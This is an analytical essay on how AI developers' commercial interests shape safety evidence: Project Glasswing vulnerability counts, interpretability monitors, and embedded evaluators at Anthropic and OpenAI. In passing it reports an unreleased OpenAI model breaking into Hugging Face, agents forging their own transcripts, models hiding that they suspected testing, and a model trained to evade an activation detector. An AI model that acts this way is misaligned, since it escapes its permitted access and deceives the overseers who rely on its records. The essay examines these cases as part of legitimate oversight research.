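Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme gave selected companies and open-source maintainers early access so they could fix their software before criminals got comparable models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and participants would pay once these ran out. Like OpenAI with Daybreak, Anthropic was selling protection against a danger that its own industry was increasing.

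The defence may still be valuable, because other developers would probably have built models with similar skills, and a head start for defenders is better than none. But the number of flaws an AI model finds is also advertising for how powerful the model is and how badly people need it, so it matters who counts them.

Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws but did not publish a full list, so few could be counted at first. The security company VulnCheck searched the CVE database, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and found 40 records that credited Anthropic or researchers linked to it.

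In May Anthropic opened a public dashboard of its vulnerability disclosures. By 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 97 were fixed.

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw without helping attackers, so the dashboard's ledger first shows a hash, a short code calculated from the details. Anyone who later sees the details can repeat the calculation, and the code won't match if Anthropic has changed them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that an entry reveals more as it moves towards publication, and that a withdrawn entry keeps its code and date. This is similar to registering drug trials, because Anthropic can't quietly drop a finding that turns out to be wrong.

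It covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, however, and most of the company's findings have not reached that stage. Anthropic now lists 37,966 candidates on the dashboard. Outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. If Anthropic sent the firms the most convincing candidates first, the rest will contain a higher share of false alarms.

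VulnCheck has followed the ledger since it opened. In June it found only 27 flaws marked as fixed, although Anthropic had announced 88 published security advisories. The one numbered flaw in Anthropic's original report was missing from it. Five months into the programme, VulnCheck counted 26,153 claimed findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of those, more than the 202 that had been fixed. Maintainers had reports of another 2,096 with no confirmed fix.

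VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it too has a commercial interest, but its figures come from Anthropic's ledger and anyone can check them. A low number of fixes doesn't mean that the flaws are imaginary, because fixes depend on maintainers, many of them unpaid, who need time to confirm a report, write a patch and test it. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the pace.

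The programme has so far protected people much less than the headline number of findings suggests. The number of serious flaws fixed would be a better measure, and the number fixed before anyone exploited them would be better still. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports on its dashboard to maintainers without outside review, and these may include false positives. Each false positive takes up maintainers' time that could have gone into a patch.

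## Interpretability tools and the choice of what safety research gets done

Developers increasingly use interpretability research on their own models to argue that the models are safe. Their accounts of what was happening inside a model are much harder to check than the software flaws that Anthropic reported, which security firms could check because anyone can read open-source code.

Better interpretability would also help AI developers sell models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI's opacity keeps it out of many financial and safety-critical uses, where a few mistakes could be very harmful.

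### From a list of numbers to a safety claim

As a language model processes text, it holds its intermediate results as activations, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic uses to translate activations into English. It has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study:

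1. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recreate the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair for making the recreated numbers as close as possible to the originals.

A description must carry information about the activation to help the reconstructor, but the training doesn't require it to be true or even readable. It could mix a useful clue with a plausible invention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings in other ways, such as changing the prompt. They also had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool were better at finding the cause of the misalignment.

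Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic uses findings like these in its alignment assessments, which support much broader claims. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from its alignment assessment, that the company's models are unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. To support such a claim with the tool, someone has to decide which activations to read, which descriptions of them to believe, and how many reassuring descriptions are enough.

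The sparse autoencoder, another common tool, breaks activations into "features" that often correspond to recognisable ideas, and it gives researchers a lot to choose from. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature readings, many of them about grammar or particular words. They tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation. When a small open model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary features mostly concerned arithmetic, while the top averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

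Averaging also lost detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time from the averaged features and 95% of the time from the ordinary ones. But it preferred the averaged features as a complete description in 77% of comparisons. The results are preliminary, and the judge was an Anthropic model.

Sometimes a much simpler method is enough. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving, and it misbehaved in none of them. It also said it suspected a test in more than 80%. The researchers then compared the model's activations on paired sentences, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real, and subtracted the difference while the model worked:

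*v* = activation(fictional) − activation(real)

new activation = old activation − *α* × *v*

Here *α* sets the strength of the change. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the results. The model mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misbehaviour rose to 8 or 9% in the worst case but stayed between 0 and 5% in most versions of the experiment. Random changes to the activations had neither effect. Even the worst figure was below the previous model's rate of about 11%.

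To its credit, Anthropic published a less flattering number than its ordinary test had produced. But the number depended on which difference the researchers calculated, and they could have reported a milder one without lying.

A reassuring result is harder to interpret than an alarming one. According to ZURB's *You can see inside the model now*, Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, has warned that such tools can miss something that is present in a model. Henry, who builds such monitoring tools, cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model's activations to evade a detector completely. They needed either access to the detector or control over the model's training. A developer has both, so if it trained a model to stop triggering its monitor, it could accidentally teach the model to evade the monitor.

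### Why outsiders can rarely repeat the reading

Anyone reading a model's activations must run the model on their own computers or get access from its developer. Anthropic has released some of its methods, including the code for its translation tool and trained versions for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in another edition of *Circuits Updates*, released the same materials for an improved version of a different tool, with an online demonstration on an open Qwen model. Outsiders can therefore test whether a method works in general, but they can't repeat a reading Anthropic took from Claude.

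METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Working on site may not help either. After an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the AI agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter these transcripts, and that about 7% of those it evaluated contained small successful forgeries. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of interpretability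 in METR's 91-page report.

OpenAI may not have been hiding anything, since existing tools work poorly on long tasks done by groups of agents. But even if better tools had existed, no outsider could have used them on that model.

Goodfire claims that people can now understand most of the neurons (the basic units of a neural network) in models with up to trillions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Open models are easier to check in principle, but few universities could afford to examine Kimi K3, one of Goodfire's examples, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Goodfire itself describes its audits as preliminary and its largest example as hand-picked.

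### Anthropic's verdict on its own monitors

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction. It had long tried to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research. A complete explanation had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was going better and had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models.

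The change was partly a response to models revealing less in their written reasoning, as OpenAI had found with Astra. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Both companies' models had also been involved in real incidents, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

Lindsey also wrote that activation-based monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still catch problems that other monitors miss.

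Anthropic sells the models these monitors watch, so this admission went against its interest. It gives customers and regulators a reason to ask what else protects them. Philip Morris, by contrast, kept its evidence against the tar test from the regulator for decades. Anthropic had made a similar admission a year earlier, when one of its researchers published an adapted internal document, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). It called current models fairly well aligned but expressed serious worry about future ones.

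The admission did Anthropic little harm, however. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 more than three weeks earlier, and calling the tools urgent but immature also helps justify giving the team more money. The admission also described the monitors' reliability only in general terms, but a customer would need to know how often they miss real misconduct and how often they raise false alarms. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its monitors, so its assessment is believable. If it later announces that they have become reliable, it will have a reason to exaggerate, and outsiders will need to see the error rates.

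### Goodfire's investors and its client

Goodfire, founded in June 2024, sells interpretability tools to other organisations. Its main product, Ember, lets customers look inside an AI model and change how it behaves. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* promoted Ember as a way to make models safer, but also to improve their performance and find new knowledge in them. The Arc Institute, an early partner, used Goodfire's tools to extract biological concepts from a model trained on DNA. Goodfire has since announced work on genomic medicine and new materials.

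Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and Amodei called this kind of research "among the best bets" for making AI understandable. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, wrote in *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* that this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire had already received money from a fund that Menlo and Anthropic run together, and one of Menlo's investors took a seat on Goodfire's board.

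AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts Anthropic's contribution at $1 million and says it came through the joint fund, which contradicts Menlo's account. If the amount is right, it bought less than 2% of Goodfire, because a company that has just raised $50 million must be worth more than that. The fund's earlier investment would add to this share. According to Longterm Wiki, Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, which would have reduced the share of any investor who didn't buy more.

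Anthropic's current stake in Goodfire is not public. It is also unclear whether the stake comes with voting rights or access to private information. There is no evidence that Anthropic has influenced Goodfire's findings.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand what had caused the company's security breaches. They discussed a possible purchase or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire. Goodfire reportedly refused to sell because it thought it could do more good on its own.

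On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four embedded evaluators. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to examine OpenAI's models during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the job as monitoring, debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help but thought it looked like contract work.

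Goodfire's interest in a good relationship with OpenAI seems to matter more than Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. At a price of $5 billion, a 2% stake would be worth $100 million, which is small beside what Goodfire's owners could gain from that relationship. But the owners did turn down a sale, which suggests that money is not all they care about. The more practical problem is the one auditors have when they also sell consulting. If Goodfire helps debug a training run and then reports on how the run went, it is partly assessing its own work.

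### What the companies study

The tobacco industry's research council shaped the science of smoking largely by choosing which questions to study. Several studies have looked for a similar pattern in AI safety by counting papers.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers into nine approaches and considered the companies' commercial incentives to pursue each one. They identified three approaches that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to gain stronger incentives to pursue: deliberately creating misaligned models to study, preventing harm from groups of interacting AI systems, and designing AI to be safe from the start.

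The first of those predictions has not held up. Anthropic now trains misaligned models on purpose and tests its interpretability tools on them, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. The August risk report also uses evidence from deliberately bad training. Delaney and colleagues saw only a weak incentive for this work, but Anthropic did it once it became useful for checking the company's own methods.

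*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. It drew on 1,178 safety and reliability papers, identified among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on AI in healthcare and finance, and on persuasive or addictive features.

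Those gaps are where bad news would hurt sales most. But both studies count publications, and companies may keep some safety research private for good reasons, such as not helping attackers. Counting papers also gives minor and major results equal weight.

### When a safety score mostly measures ability

A company can also choose research that makes its product better and call the result safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*, a study of whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They first gave each model a capability score based on its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning:

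capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

Each *z* is the model's result on one test, adjusted so that tests are comparable. The weights *w* capture as much of the difference between models as possible. Ren and colleagues then ranked dozens of models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. One was TruthfulQA, which uses questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model. Some other tests, including tests of whether a model tells users what they want to hear, did not follow this pattern. On WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models showed more of this dangerous knowledge.

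The study's practical lesson is that if a score would have improved anyway, its improvement is poor evidence that money spent on safety research achieved anything. This holds even though a capable model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer for someone asking about medicine, and we can't determine from a correlation across models whether a particular safety technique works.

Goodfire's work is hard to classify by this standard. The company has used interpretability to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. Fewer hallucinations make a model both safer and easier to sell.

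### Does ownership steer the research?

Critics of developer-led safety research argue that developers favour remedies that let them keep building and selling models. Anthropic's new priorities fit that description, because a monitor lets a company deploy a model nobody fully understands, whereas a complete explanation of the model, if anyone could produce one, might show that it should not be deployed.

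But there was also a technical reason for the change. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but much simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind. Nanda also pointed out that the Sonnet 4.5 experiment had succeeded by subtracting activations, without using the results of years of more ambitious work.

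Nanda's team now judges its methods on "proxy tasks", which researchers can measure today and use to stand in for problems they expect later. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the team's plan, objects that the plan doesn't explain how anyone would notice when a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. That is a particular risk inside a company, where people are likely to support a task that improves the next model whether or not researchers can still learn much about safety from it.

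Google DeepMind has much the same commercial interests as Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers without a product might still have chosen the same short horizon. Henry reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that he saw "material risk" from AI powerful enough to prevail against humanity within 6 to 18 months. Anyone who believes that has good reason to prefer a useful monitor next year to a complete theory in ten years.

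Where researchers work and what data they can access also affect which safety research gets done. Many of Goodfire's researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people who join a developer may already prefer the kind of research it does. University researchers can't easily study how a chatbot affects its users without the company's records. This explains some of the gaps Strauss and colleagues found, but it is still largely a matter of ownership, because the company decides who gets the records.

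Charities and governments have no model to sell, so their funding offers a rough comparison with that of developers. In 2025 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Several involved interpretability, so the field would probably be popular even if developers didn't profit from it. The comparison is imperfect because Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic was also among the backers of a £15 million alignment research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched that year.

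Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, instead budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. This approach is close to the safety by design that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. Companies may neglect it because it could slow them down, or because they doubt it will work on large language models.

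The evidence supports a limited version of the critics' claim. Ownership is probably not a major reason that interpretability is popular, but it may be one reason companies publish so little about the harm their products do in use. A better test would be to follow researchers who move between companies and universities and see whether their topics change. The researchers would need the same access to models and user records in both places, which only the developers can currently provide.

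## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Only a developer can let outsiders examine its unreleased models or training records. Until recently, developers mostly invited outside evaluators to test finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

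In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised much the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to be able to hold it accountable but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can read that information and tell the public what they conclude. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, so it matters a great deal how independent the evaluator is and how much it may reveal.

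### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. The six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. That is an improvement on METR's review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, which the company could have blocked.

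OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four evaluators. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Nearly all the tools and systems that Anthropic's risk assessors use | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
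| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, through interpretability | The models' internal activity | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rules |
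| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, with nothing about unreleased models |

Anthropic describes METR's access as ongoing. At OpenAI, Apollo's team of six has four months of access, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks. METR and Transluce take no payment for these assessments, but METR accepts free tokens from the companies, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs.

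Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

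The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is a serious limit, because the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

### Altman's promise of employee access

Altman made his promise on 12 September, in response to Anthropic's. NPR quotes him as promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Transluce says the access it received is not comparable to that.

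Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

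Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But employees often know undocumented things, and they may not volunteer them with the company listening. The House inquiry into the 737 MAX found no sign that Boeing's certification staff had passed on the alarming simulator result.

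OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

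Developers have good reason to be careful about giving outside evaluators access, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, someone probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes nothing sensitive was reached in either incident.

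That could justify keeping OpenAI's most valuable secrets on its own machines. It is a weaker reason to restrict conversations with employees, and Altman presumably knew about the security risks when he made his promise. OpenAI now presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets that pledge but falls short of Altman's promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

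Apollo's experience shows how little bargaining power the evaluators have. On 29 September it argued that meaningful testing required the same access as an employee, but seven weeks later it accepted much less. Accepting was probably sensible, since refusing would have left it with no access, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work.

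### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

METR's first large piece of work from inside Anthropic appeared on 5 November. It was an attempt to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The result bears directly on whether Anthropic has reached its own danger threshold, a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees to the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

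The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, a score that used to rise by 10 points a year would now be rising by 19.

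The figure depends heavily on how METR did the analysis. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this number was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

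These estimates fall on both sides of Anthropic's threshold, so they cannot show whether the company has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

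METR's access also showed that Anthropic had sounded more certain in public than in private. The public version of the August Risk Report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

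Anthropic's public statement made a borderline case sound clear, though the statement was not false and the company had private doubts on both sides of the question. Nobody outside the company could have known the case was borderline without seeing the private report. This is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluation gives the public information it would not otherwise get.

It is weaker evidence that METR would publish something truly damaging. Fast research worries people who fear losing control of AI, but it may appeal to investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Dario Amodei had also warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

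### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could freely state its conclusions about risk, but it could not publish most of its reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

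For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator can learn that an ordinary outsider can't. EconoTimes described the right more narrowly, as covering certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the evidence showed which uses of AI had sped up Anthropic's research most, publishing it could help competitors go faster too, which is what people worried about this risk want to avoid. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, so readers can't tell which purpose was behind a borderline redaction.

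METR did negotiate useful protections. It could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on redacted information. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know roughly what is missing, unlike the doctors who read only the published antidepressant trials.

But METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that experts are most likely to favour a client without noticing when evidence is ambiguous. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement where they have most reason to check it.

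Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had anticipated this problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an agreed way to check it, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra recommends publishing the evidence so that other people can argue about it and standards can develop.

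A second evaluator could reduce the problem without making any secrets public. If another organisation estimated Anthropic's speed from the same evidence before seeing METR's figure, readers would learn how much that figure depended on METR's judgement. The second team should have different donors and friends from METR's, or the two might agree because of shared ties rather than the evidence.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter and standard

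The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set minimum terms for this work. On 18 September it published an open letter that has attracted more than 100 signatures (AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026)). The letter asks that:

- evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the company
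- companies admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements
- evaluators publish their findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions for specific purposes such as security, privacy and critical intellectual property
- companies do not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings
- evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

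OpenAI's programme clearly fails the last condition. It does better on the second, with four evaluators working on different questions. Anthropic comes much closer on access, but its right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment was broader than the letter allows.

Some signatories would benefit from the letter because they work for organisations that hope to do the evaluations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also evaluates Anthropic's models. Many others have no such interest, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed two months before Transluce accepted lesser access from OpenAI.

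The letter cites the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, as an example of such terms. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially. It also requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts, including shares in the company or its competitors. A checklist at the end restates these rules as questions. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt the standard.

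### Job offers and former employees

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examined the AEF-1 standard. He found no sign in its roughly 19 pages that it draws on the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, and roughly a third cite its writers' own work.

One question on the checklist is whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals normally ask authors about past competing interests too. *PNAS*, for example, covers the previous 48 months.

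Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One of the METR evaluators who assessed Anthropic's research speed was talking to Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No". A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that assessed OpenAI, and its checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-authored a Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o.

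The job talks are the most serious of these conflicts. A former employee may be biased for or against the company, but also knows how it works. Someone hoping to be hired has an obvious reason to please the company now. METR deserves some credit because its own disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks. But readers learn from the disclosures only that one person may have been biased. They can't work out what effect that had, because Anthropic has redacted most of the important evidence.

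METR says that it reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest. Its policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), includes a sensible test. Staff should write down every potential conflict and how the person involved contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many would if they learned that an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The simple remedy is to take that person off the assessment when the talks begin. This would have been hard for METR with only about two and a half full-time staff on the project, which is a reason to have a larger team.

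OpenAI's rules for its embedded evaluators provide for cooling-off periods, which normally make someone wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it assessed. A long enough wait would make a job offer much less tempting. It would also make evaluators harder to recruit, because the field has few experts and many of them want to be able to work for a developer later.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. OpenAI could therefore control an organisation that evaluated Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with two American heart associations' rules for writing medical guidelines, which let people with ties to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. The gap in AEF-1 is relevant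 to Goodfire, which evaluates OpenAI and has received investment from Anthropic, though nothing suggests that Anthropic controls it.

### Donors who own part of the industry

Evaluators that refuse the companies' money need other funding, and much of the private money for AI safety comes from people who became rich through AI. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran a charity's AI programme before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the Forum.

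According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue, and donations from OpenAI employees made up another 6%. The companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce says the donations were unrestricted and that it refuses any money that would give a donor control over what it publishes.

It's unclear whether this money would make Transluce's work at OpenAI harsher or more lenient. Five times as much came from employees of a rival as from OpenAI's own, so the donors might gain from a harsh report, but they might lose if bad news about one developer hurt the whole industry. Many of them probably care more about safety than about share prices, since they gave money to an organisation that looks for faults in AI models. Still, offending both groups of employees would be expensive for an evaluator that gets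 more than a third of its revenue from them.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a harsher case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to step aside.

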